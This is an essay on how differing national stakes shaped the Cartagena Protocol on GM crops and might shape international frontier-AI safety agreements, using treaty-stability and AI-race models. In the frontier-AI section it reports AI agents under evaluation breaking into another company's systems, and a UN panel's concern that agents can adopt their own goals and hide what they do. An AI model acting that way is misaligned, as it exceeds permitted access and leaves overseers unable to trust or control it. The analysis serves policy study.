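# Divergent National Stakes in Risky Technology: Biosafety, GM Crops and International AI Safety Agreements

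## GM crops, frontier AI and the states that disagree about them

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by inserting DNA from another species. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both cases a handful of countries make the technology, most others buy it, and the profits and possible harms are unevenly distributed. This led to years of diplomatic conflict over GM crops before governments adopted a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in 2000. The conflict over frontier AI is more recent. Governments have issued declarations, companies have made promises, and in September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards.

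### GM crops

Farmers have bred plants selectively for thousands of years. In the 1970s scientists published the first techniques for joining genetic material from several sources, which let them make combinations that would never arise in nature. According to Tsioumani (2021) in *Biosafety*, the first GM food on the US market was the Flavr Savr, a tomato with a longer shelf life, which was introduced in 1994 and failed commercially. Two crops that came soon after set off a worldwide argument: Bt cotton, which produces its own insecticide, and Roundup-ready soybeans, which survive spraying with the weedkiller glyphosate.

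Supporters promised higher yields, more nutritious food, plants that could withstand pests and harsh conditions, and less need for fertiliser and herbicide. Opponents feared that modified genes might spread to the crops' wild relatives (gene flow), that the plants might reduce biodiversity by harming beneficial insects or pushing farmers towards growing the same few varieties everywhere, and that eating them might expose people to unexpected toxins or allergens. They also feared that a few companies might end up controlling the seed supply, with small farmers in poor countries dependent on them. Laboratory tests could not settle this last concern, unlike the others. It had some basis in industry practice, since by Tsioumani's account developers concentrated on a small number of crops that suited the farms and markets of rich countries.

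The argument continues. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of the chemical and seed company BASF, says that existing regulation has dealt adequately with any risks. Decades of products on the market give that view some support, though the reviewers make the point only in passing and their employer has a financial interest in it.

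Diplomats use a different term, living modified organism (LMO). Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines an LMO as a living organism with "a novel combination of genetic material" that comes from modern biotechnology. Modern biotechnology covers laboratory work on DNA and other nucleic acids, and the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, but not traditional breeding. GM seed and whole kernels of GM maize are LMOs because they can grow. Cooking oil from the same maize is not living, so the Protocol does not cover it.

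### Frontier AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, where older programs typically did one. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, writes that a few years ago AI could answer questions or generate text, and that it now writes computer code, helps scientists discover medicines and increasingly acts on its own with little supervision. A system that acts this way is called an agent. Developers build the models by deep learning, in which a program works through very large amounts of data and adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few countries have one.

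The set of models that count as frontier AI also changes over time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of promises by AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model that qualified in 2024 may therefore no longer qualify today, whereas a soybean with an inserted gene remains an LMO.

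Misuse is the risk that a person uses AI to cause harm on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Loss of control is harder, partly because experts define it differently. For Bengio and colleagues, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February they judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems were not capable of this. Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition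 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The panel found that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and people did halt the breach, so the February judgement may still hold under its stricter definition, but it predates the most relevant event. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the second, so a change of leadership does not explain the change of tone.

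Agreements also deal with serious incidents, meaning harm that has already happened and that other governments would want to hear about. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company would not obviously meet this definition, which suggests that much can depend on how a reporting duty is worded.

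### Producers, wealthy importers and developing states

Producer states have firms that develop and export the technology. The United States is the clearest case in both fields. In the Cartagena Protocol negotiations, it sided with the "Miami Group" of exporting countries, which wanted free trade in GM commodities. It is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its government joined a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. But the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had no American or Chinese leader among its 22 signatories when it appeared on 21 September. The list is still open, so their absence is only weak evidence of opposition.

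Wealthy importing states mainly buy or use the technology, and they have regulators who can keep a product out. The European Union was in this position on GM crops. It entered the negotiations just after the mad cow disease crisis, under heavy public pressure, and wanted rules for all GM products. Norway is a clear example for AI. Its prime minister is listed first on the September call for mandatory testing by companies before release and shared reporting of serious incidents by governments. The EU fits this group less well on AI because it has its own frontier developer, the French company Mistral AI.

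Developing states that produce little and regulate little have a different problem, because others often design the technology without them in mind. In late 2002, food shortages threatened up to 13 million people in southern Africa with starvation. Tsioumani recounts that it then emerged that three-quarters of the maize the United States had donated could be GM. The grain was whole, so farmers could have planted it, and the United States refused to mill it first. Lesotho and Swaziland accepted it anyway, while Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe said they would accept it if it was milled. Zambia investigated and then rejected it, which suggests that a state with few regulators can still refuse a technology, though here that meant turning down food during a shortage.

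Kenya is an example of this group on AI. President William Ruto signed the September call, which asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population already uses AI in some countries, while probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. When the United Nations launched the scientific panel's preliminary report in July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist", and that communities elsewhere may come to depend on systems built without them in mind.

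### Stake, risk estimate and risk tolerance

Two governments can vote the same way on a technology for unrelated reasons. A state's material stake is what it stands to gain or lose: profits, jobs, cheaper food, export markets and exposure to damage. Its risk estimate combines how likely it thinks a harm is with how bad the harm would be. Its risk tolerance is how much expected harm it will accept for a given benefit.

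Simple arithmetic distinguishes these. A state accepts the technology if *p* × *L* is no greater than *t* × *b*, where *b* is the benefit to the state, *p* is the probability it assigns to the harm, *L* is the size of the loss, and *t* is the expected harm it will accept per unit of benefit. The numbers below are invented, and *L* is 2,000 in every row.

| State | Benefit (*b*) | Probability (*p*) | Expected harm (*p* × *L*) | Tolerance (*t*) | Harm it will accept (*t* × *b*) | Decision |
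|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | Accept |
| B | 20 | 1% | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| C | 100 | 4% | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | Refuse |
| D | 100 | 1% | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | Refuse |

B refuses because it gains little, C because it thinks the harm more likely, and D because it tolerates less risk. Evidence that lowered C's probability to 1% would change C's decision but not B's or D's. B would accept if its benefit doubled, and D would also need its benefit to double. In practice the loss, *L*, also differs between states, and it depends partly on the stake (what a state has to lose) and partly on the estimate (how bad it believes the harm would be).

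Zambia's refusal of GM maize was partly a judgement about safety, since the government cited environmental grounds. But the government also wanted to protect the country's farm exports to Europe, where GM rules were strict. More safety data from American laboratories would not have removed that material stake.

The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, produced a disagreement about the risk itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI granted that the immediate lesson was neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that this treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary corporate liability. If they are right, better management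 at the companies would remove much of the danger, but if the Panel is right, a similar incident could happen even at a well-run company, and governments should put the probability higher.

To a large extent, frontier AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable. Under the Seoul commitments, each firm defines the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", with input from trusted actors, including the government of the country where it is headquartered "as appropriate". A country without a frontier company therefore has no assured part in deciding how much risk is too much, even if some of the harm would occur there. The commitments also say that thresholds should align with international agreements to which the firm's home government is a party, which gives other states a reason to want such agreements.

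Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a government is restricting a technology out of caution or to protect domestic producers, because a government has little reason to admit to protectionism. During the GM negotiations, exporters suspected that countries would cite caution to refuse imports when their real aim was to protect local farmers.

### Treaties, declarations and voluntary commitments

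A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States usually join in two steps. A government signs to signal support for the text, and later ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. Once the treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are its parties. The European Commission (2000) separated these steps when it proposed that the European Community, the EU's legal arm at the time, sign the Cartagena Protocol "subject to subsequent conclusion", where "conclusion" is the EU's word for the binding step. The Protocol came into force on 11 September 2003, more than three years after its adoption, and now has over 170 parties. The Convention on Biological Diversity scheduled their twelfth meeting for October 2026 in Yerevan. Which states are parties also affects what the rules cover, because the Protocol defines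 "export" as a movement from one party to another.

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, leaders from the EU and ten countries, including the United States, affirmed a "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI. The declaration is a statement of shared intentions that no parliament had to ratify, and a state that ignores it breaks no treaty.

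A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government makes without a legal duty to do so. Sixteen companies made the original Seoul commitments, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined later. The strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the companies cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The same text lets them change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments and companies also pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents.

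### The Convention, the Protocol and the WTO

International rules on GM crops come from environmental law and from trade law, and a single cargo of GM maize can fall under both.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties, has been in force since December 1993. It aims to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It also requires its parties to manage the risks of living modified organisms (LMOs) at home, and its Article 19(3) provided the basis for a separate agreement on those risks.

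The Cartagena Protocol regulates the movement of living modified organisms (LMOs) across borders. Its aim is to protect biodiversity, taking human health into account. Before the first shipment of an LMO such as GM seed, the exporting side must notify the importing party, which may refuse the shipment even if the scientific evidence of harm is incomplete.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the trade rules its members have agreed, including rules on food safety and plant and animal health that can apply to LMOs. In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina used its dispute settlement procedure to challenge the EU's handling of GM approvals.

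## How uneven gains and risks decide which states will sign

Most theory about which states will sign a safety agreement comes from research on pollution treaties. In the 1990s, political scientists tried to predict what each government would ask for in negotiations, while economists asked why a government would keep to an agreement that nobody could enforce. Their reasoning also applies to GM crops and frontier AI wherever one state's choices expose others to harm.

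### Pushers, draggers, intermediates and bystanders

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, sorted states by how much damage an environmental problem does to them (ecological vulnerability) and how much it costs them to reduce the problem (abatement costs). They measured costs as a share of national income, since the same expense is a greater burden on a smaller economy.

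| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of action** | Bystander: could afford strict rules but has little reason to want them | Pusher: demands strict rules |
| **High cost of action** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

Costs change, so states can move between groups. West Germany announced that it would phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, after its government concluded that substitutes were close to commercial use.

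*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reports a mixed record for its own theory. The predictions largely held for the ozone negotiations, but in the acid rain talks only the pushers behaved as expected, and most other states were passive. Rowlands applied the theory to climate policy in 1995 and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as it predicted. With three possible responses, random guesses would have got about eight right, so the theory did better than chance but was too inaccurate to forecast how a particular government will vote.

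For GM crops or AI, exposure to harm takes the place of ecological vulnerability. A country that exports GM maize and sees little danger in it would be a dragger. A wealthy importer with no GM industry and a worried public would be a pusher, even if the worry is out of proportion, because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments act on the damage they perceive. West Germany, for example, changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had hurt their forests. The table does not account separately for risk tolerance, so two governments with the same stake and the same estimate of the danger would land in the same box even if one was far more cautious.

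### Agreements that nobody can enforce

A state that wants strict rules may still prefer that others bear the cost of them. No world government can punish it for staying out of a treaty, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members stay because membership is in their interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) builds its analysis on this point. Economists took their usual test of stability from research on cartels. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what all the others have decided (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008, *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*).

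In symbols, let *M* be the group of members and *π*(*M*) a state's payoff when that group has signed. The two conditions are:

- for every member *i*, *π*ᵢ(*M*) ≥ *π*ᵢ(*M* without *i*)
- for every outsider *j*, *π*ⱼ(*M*) ≥ *π*ⱼ(*M* with *j* added)

A member deciding whether to stay in an agreement compares staying with leaving while the others carry on. Membership is harder to justify this way than when the alternative is no agreement at all. A state can gain a great deal from an agreement and still leave, because it expects the remaining members to go on protecting it. Economists call this free riding.

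Barrett's models showed that such agreements achieve little when a large number of countries share the problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found, however, that three countries could be too many for some problems, while 200 were few enough for others.

Treaty members can threaten to punish free riders, but punishment usually hurts whoever carries it out. Barrett (1999) therefore concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes penalties too severe to be credible. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, addressed this problem by banning trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls. Members had a reason to enforce the ban, since production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

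Members can also pay reluctant states to join. In 1999 Barrett thought that such side payments, used alone, had virtually no effect on what an agreement could sustain, because the payers can free ride too. In his reading of the Montreal case, the payments to developing countries mainly changed what rich countries had to hold each other to, from cutting their own emissions to paying. The threat of trade restrictions enforced the agreement, and the payments made it fair to use that threat against poorer states.

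Two years later he found conditions under which payments do much more. According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, this happens when states differ so strongly that some will clearly never join without payment. The states that care most then have a reason to pay for wider participation, because they cannot hope that the others will join anyway.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge used a model with two types of country to examine which differences between countries matter. When all countries were alike, a stable agreement had at most three members, and making them unequal changed little without payments between countries. Payments also achieved little if countries differed only in the cost of cutting emissions, because as membership grew, the low-cost countries' incentive to leave grew faster than the money available to keep them. If countries differed in the damage they suffered, payments from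 one or two badly affected countries could hold together an agreement with many members, and the wider the difference, the more members it could have.

In the model, every extra tonne of pollution does the same damage, which keeps the mathematics solvable but leaves out tipping points and catastrophes. Despite this limit, the result suggests that side payments look unpromising for AI agreements if states differ mainly in what a safety rule would cost their companies, but look better if a few states expect to suffer much more harm than the rest.

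### A worked example

Suppose a producer state, a wealthy importer and a developing state are considering a safety rule that works only if all three adopt it. The numbers here are illustrative. Under the rule, the producer loses 10 and avoids harm worth 6, while the importer loses 2 and avoids harm worth 11. The developing state ends up 2 worse off, perhaps because it has to hire extra inspectors.

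| State | Net effect of the rule | Possible side payment | Net effect after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | −4 | receives 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Wealthy importer | +9 | pays 7 | +2 |
| Developing state | −2 | receives 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +3 | 0 | +3 |

Without payments, two of the three states refuse to sign, although the rule would leave the group 3 better off. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay argue in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that such waste is normal when states cannot pay each other. Here the importer can offer the producer more than 4 and the developing state more than 2, and still gain if the two payments total less than 9.

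The deal is self-enforcing because the rule works only if all three states take part, so none can leave and keep the benefit. If the rule instead protected the importer just as well without the developing state, the importer would have no reason to pay that state anything. If there were a second wealthy importer with the same gain of 9, each importer might wait for the other to pay.

An agreement that depends on one government's caution could fail after an election. Suppose the importer's 11 is an expected harm of 5.5 that its government counts double out of caution. If a less cautious government takes office and counts it once, the importer's gain falls from 9 to 3.5, which would not cover the producer's loss of 4, let alone the developing state's loss of 2 as well. The bargain then fails, though neither the technology nor the evidence has changed. The importer needs 8 to cover its own cost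 and the two payments, so the bargain holds only if its government multiplies the expected harm by more than about 1.45.

The importer has another option, which is to refuse the product and skip the negotiations. Let *s* be the share of the harm it avoids by refusing alone, at the same cost of 2. Refusal is then worth 11*s* − 2. The agreement is worth at most 3 to the importer once it has made both payments (9 − 4 − 2), so paying is better only if

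11*s* − 2 < 3, or *s* < 5/11 (about 45%).

Customs officers can turn back a shipment of GM seed. If that stopped 90% of the harm, refusal would be worth 7.9 and the importer would have little reason to pay for restraint. If it stopped only 10%, refusal would be worth −0.9, which is worse than doing nothing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives as one reason for such agreements that national borders cannot contain AI-related harm. If so, *s*, the share of harm that refusal stops, is small for AI, though how small depends on the kind of harm. Importing states would then have more reason to pay for restraint than they had with GM crops.

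### Models of AI races

The example has one producer. Formal models of AI usually have two, and each can speed up by taking less care.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give each state a research capability *x* and let it choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1 (a different *s* from the one above). Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. Higher performance makes winning more likely, and the winner deploys the technology. With probability *s* this goes well, and otherwise a disaster hits both states equally. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for enmity. State *i*'s expected payoff is

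*s*ᵢ × Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − *η*) × *s*ⱼ × Pr(*j* wins).

A race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Suppose any lead guarantees victory and both states know the gap in capability between them. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity between the states, *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.9, the leader would accept a 50% chance of disaster to stay ahead when the gap is 0.45, but no chance of disaster when the gap is 0.9 or more.

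Information about a rival can therefore help or hurt. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness was safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races. Their example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned otherwise in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They chose such cases to illustrate the model, so the history does not test it.

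In the model, states can also differ in how averse they are to the risk of a disaster. A careful state chooses less safety when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful, so low risk aversion in one country makes the others less safe too. The model treats democracies as the careful states, partly by analogy with research on military casualties, which is weak evidence for a claim about AI.

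*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about unequal producers. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work). A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both states lose *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

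| Outcome | Equal states | Frontrunner well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both pause, but only if each trusts the other to | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

Inequality helps in one way, because unequal states both pause without needing to trust each other once *C* passes 3.6, while equal states do so only once it passes 8.9. But inequality also creates a range of *C* in which the laggard exploits the frontrunner's caution. Roussel and colleagues do not include side payments, though their formulas could accommodate one. At *C* = 2, the laggard expects 0.21 if it races and 0.12 if both states pause, while the frontrunner expects 0.51 and 0.88 in the same two cases. If value can be transferred, the frontrunner could pay the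 laggard 0.1 to stop and still be far better off. The money would then come from the leading producer, whereas in the three-state example the producer received it.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, none of which measure how much a government would give up to prevent that loss of control. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

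The compensation could be technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when being first brings large rewards, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a difference in safety knowledge and assumes that the follower accumulates this knowledge at half the leader's rate. In the model, catch-up time is the number of months the leader could halt, starting immediately, and still remain ahead. A leader with a long catch-up time can exercise some caution without any agreement. But a follower that knows less about safety is still dangerous while the leader waits, which gives the leader a selfish reason to share its safety research.

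Sharing the winnings could also slow a race. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the follower receives a share *S* of the prize. Leading is better than following only if the prize is worth more than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), where *I* is the leader's investment and *π* here is the chance that safety research has succeeded. Raising the follower's share from 10% to 40% quadruples that threshold. The players are identical AI labs, so the result is weak evidence of what a strong state would concede to a weak one.

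### Governments, companies and rivals

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker, but real governments are often divided. When European countries negotiated a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, Britain's environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Downie (2020), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, describes the political scientist Robert Putnam's view that governments bargain at two levels, with other states and with interest groups and agencies at home. A coalition at home can block a deal that would benefit the country as a whole.

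Companies are well placed to form such a coalition. In the worked example, the producer's cost of 10 might fall on a few firms, while the whole population shares the 6 in avoided harm. A payment to the government would not compensate those firms unless the government passed the money on, and they would have good reason to lobby against the rule. Lobbying can also favour strict rules. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries with an interest in selling pollution-control technology supported stricter limits. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, argues that domestic politics can obstruct cooperation but that well-designed treaties can take advantage of it.

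Relative power is a more serious difficulty between military rivals. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* measures rivalry. The two states' security then adds up to (1 − *ψ*) times their combined capability. At *ψ* = 1 this total is zero whatever they do, so there is no joint gain to share, and any discovery the leader hands over lowers its own security by as much as it raises the laggard's. That would rule out Stafford and Trager's exchange. But the formula has no term for disaster, and even bitter rivals would both gain from preventing one that would hurt them both. They might not act on that shared interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed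 unacceptable.

Side payments also encourage states to exaggerate their reluctance. The producer in the worked example loses 4 but could claim to lose 6.5, and the importer would still gain 0.5 after paying both states what they asked. If the producer claimed 7.5, the demands would total 9.5, more than the importer's gain of 9, and the importer would reject a deal that could have benefited everyone. Some states may also sign without meaning to do much. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect draggers that join a treaty to comply poorly and to use their membership to extract resources from the others.

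Slechten shows in *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* that hidden costs can prevent two countries from reaching the best agreement, and proposes that an agency certify a country's costs before negotiations start. For AI, an auditor could probably check what a testing rule would cost a company. Checking how much a government fears the harm would be much harder, and an importer that expects to pay has a reason to understate its fear.

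## How exporters, importers and developing states negotiated the Cartagena Protocol

Developing countries asked for international biosafety rules before GM crops were traded. Tsioumani traces the demand to the negotiations on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which began in 1987. The 1992 Convention obliged its parties to consider a protocol on living modified organisms (LMOs). Rafe Pomerance, the State Department official in charge of US biosafety policy until 1999, writes in *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000) that this wording made negotiations a virtual certainty. The US government had argued against a protocol because, in its view, ten years of experience had revealed no serious threat from GM organisms, and invasive species were doing more obvious damage.

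Other governments went ahead, and experts met in Madrid in July 1995. They unanimously supported capacity-building and advance informed agreement, meaning consent before a first shipment. Only some wanted rules on socio-economic effects, liability or finance, according to *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), a summary by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. In November 1995 the Convention's parties met in Jakarta and set up a working group to draft the protocol.

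The group met six times. Delegates spent the first three meetings (Aarhus in July 1996, then Montreal in May and October 1997) listing issues and assembling a draft from governments' submissions. They started bargaining in Montreal in February 1998. In August they cut the draft from 45 articles to 40, but 13 of those were entirely in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. When the sixth meeting opened in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the text still had more than 670 brackets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000).

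Falkner (2000), in *Regulating biotech trade*, reports that the world area of GM crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, while delegates were drafting the protocol. A consent procedure that would have cost exporters almost nothing in 1995 now threatened a large trade. Falkner describes how a dispute between rich and poor countries became a conflict between the United States and the EU. Pomerance adds that officials with environmental interests had dominated the early sessions, and that governments had not finished consulting their other agencies when they reached Cartagena.

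### The five groups

| Group | Members | Main interest | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | Agricultural exports | Consent for seed but not grain; no change to WTO rights |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries | Control over imports that many of them could not assess | Consent for all LMOs; precaution; liability; socio-economic considerations |
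| European Union | EU member states | A worried public, and strict approval rules that exporters might challenge | Precaution; identification of GM grain |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland | Mixed; Japan was the largest importer of LMOs | Equal status for trade and environmental agreements |
| Central and Eastern European states | Among others, Hungary and Russia | Several hoped to join the EU | Consent for all LMOs, with a separate paragraph on grain; precaution |

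The Miami Group took its name from a meeting in that city in the summer of 1998, and Canada usually spoke for it. Ethiopia often spoke for the Like-Minded Group, whose members, by the group's own count, had 80% of the world's population. These countries had the most to gain from a treaty because most of Asia, Africa and Latin America lacked the scientists and officials to judge a shipment. A state with experienced regulators can assess and turn away a product without help.

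The United States had signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it could not become a party to the Protocol and attended the negotiations as an observer. Its exporters would still have to meet the import rules of countries that joined, so Pomerance thought it had a substantial interest in the outcome. The negotiators worked by consensus, so its five partners in the Miami Group, which were parties to the Convention, could block a text that the United States disliked. Falkner reports that other governments also admitted American negotiators to the informal talks because they recognized the country's dominance in the business. In Montreal, an American also advised the group that checked the legal drafting.

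### Collapse at Cartagena

The sixth meeting overran by three days and still produced no agreed text. Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then led a small group of negotiators in further talks for a day and most of a night. He suspended the conference at 5 a.m. on 24 February 1999.

Three groups submitted written proposals, which are annexed to the Convention on Biological Diversity's report. The Like-Minded Group wanted to require consent before the first shipment of every living modified organism (LMO), but would let an importing state waive this for grain. In return, it had offered to give up a long list of other demands, including an article on liability and the coverage of products made from LMOs. The EU proposed letting the first meeting of the parties decide how the consent procedure should apply to grain. The Miami Group wanted to keep grain out of the procedure, and most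 of its sixteen points were proposed deletions elsewhere in the draft.

Mayr later said that everyone except the Miami Group had made concessions. According to the campaign group GRAIN, the Ethiopian negotiator Tewolde Egziabher made the same complaint at the closing session: "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries." Pomerance argues that no agreement was better than a bad one, and that the last proposal would have restricted trade through unworkable procedures. The written proposals support Mayr's account of who made concessions. The danger to exporters also looks smaller in them than Pomerance suggests. He describes a system that could have required a permit for every shipment of grain, but the Like-Minded Group's final text required consent only before the first shipment.

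### From Vienna to Montreal

Mayr met the groups' spokespersons in Montreal in July 1999 and brought the groups together again in Vienna in September. There he seated two spokespersons from each group at a round table and drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to decide who spoke next. BRIDGES Weekly Trade News Digest (1999) reported no major breakthrough in Vienna, but the groups agreed on some basic concepts for handling grain and for the protocol's relationship with trade law.

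Trade ministers then met in Seattle late in 1999. Canada and Japan had proposed a WTO working group on biotechnology, and the United States wanted new trade rules for GM products. Either step might have moved the subject from an environmental forum to one devoted to freer trade. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, accepted a working group in a deal with the United States, and EU member governments rebuked him for it. The Seattle conference collapsed amid mass protests, and the working group was never formed. Tsioumani counts this failure among the reasons for the success in Montreal two months later. Falkner is less sure, because supporters of a strong protocol could also see from the proposals that the WTO might take up the issue if the protocol talks failed.

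The Montreal session opened on 24 January 2000 and nearly failed too. The Like-Minded Group unexpectedly reopened the question of which LMOs the Protocol should cover. Some observers thought it did this to gain leverage on other points. On the second-to-last day, the Miami Group said it wanted to reopen articles already settled, and all the other groups refused. Ministers had arrived by then, and Mayr met the groups separately through the night. Delegates adopted the Protocol at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January.

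### Grain and seed

The Miami Group would accept a consent procedure for seed, fish and other organisms intended for release into the environment. It refused one for commodities, meaning grain and other LMOs for food, animal feed or processing. Commodities made up most of its members' LMO exports, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that took part as an observer.

The exporters argued that grain on its way to a mill or feedlot does not enter the environment. One American delegate also pointed out that US shipments already mixed GM and ordinary grain (Multinational Monitor, 1999), so exporters would have needed separate storage and transport to identify what was in a cargo. The developing countries replied that commodities made up most of the trade, and that a protocol without them would cover little. The exporters' environmental argument also had a weakness, because farmers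 can plant whole kernels, as southern African governments feared they would in 2002.

The Miami Group also argued that any government could already regulate imports under its own laws, and that a treaty would do little for a country with porous borders. Pomerance warned that a full consent system might require so much staff and money that it made food harder to obtain. These are reasonable points about enforcement, but an importing state with few scientists also lacks information, and a treaty can oblige exporting countries to provide it.

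The compromise in Article 11 exempts commodities from the consent procedure. Instead, a party that approves a GM crop for its own market must inform the Biosafety Clearing-House, an information exchange that the Protocol set up. Importing states decide under their domestic law whether to let the crop in. The Like-Minded Group therefore gave up its main demand, while the Miami Group accepted a separate procedure and some labelling.

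Delegates settled labelling last. In February 1999 the EU had wanted documents to list the specific LMOs that a grain shipment might contain. The final text requires only a statement that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and that they are not intended for release into the environment, and it leaves the details to be decided within two years of the Protocol's entry into force. Some delegates had expected the final dispute to be about precaution. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, others pointed out that each side could interpret the compromise on precaution in its own way, whereas documentation had an immediate cost.

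### Precaution and trade rules

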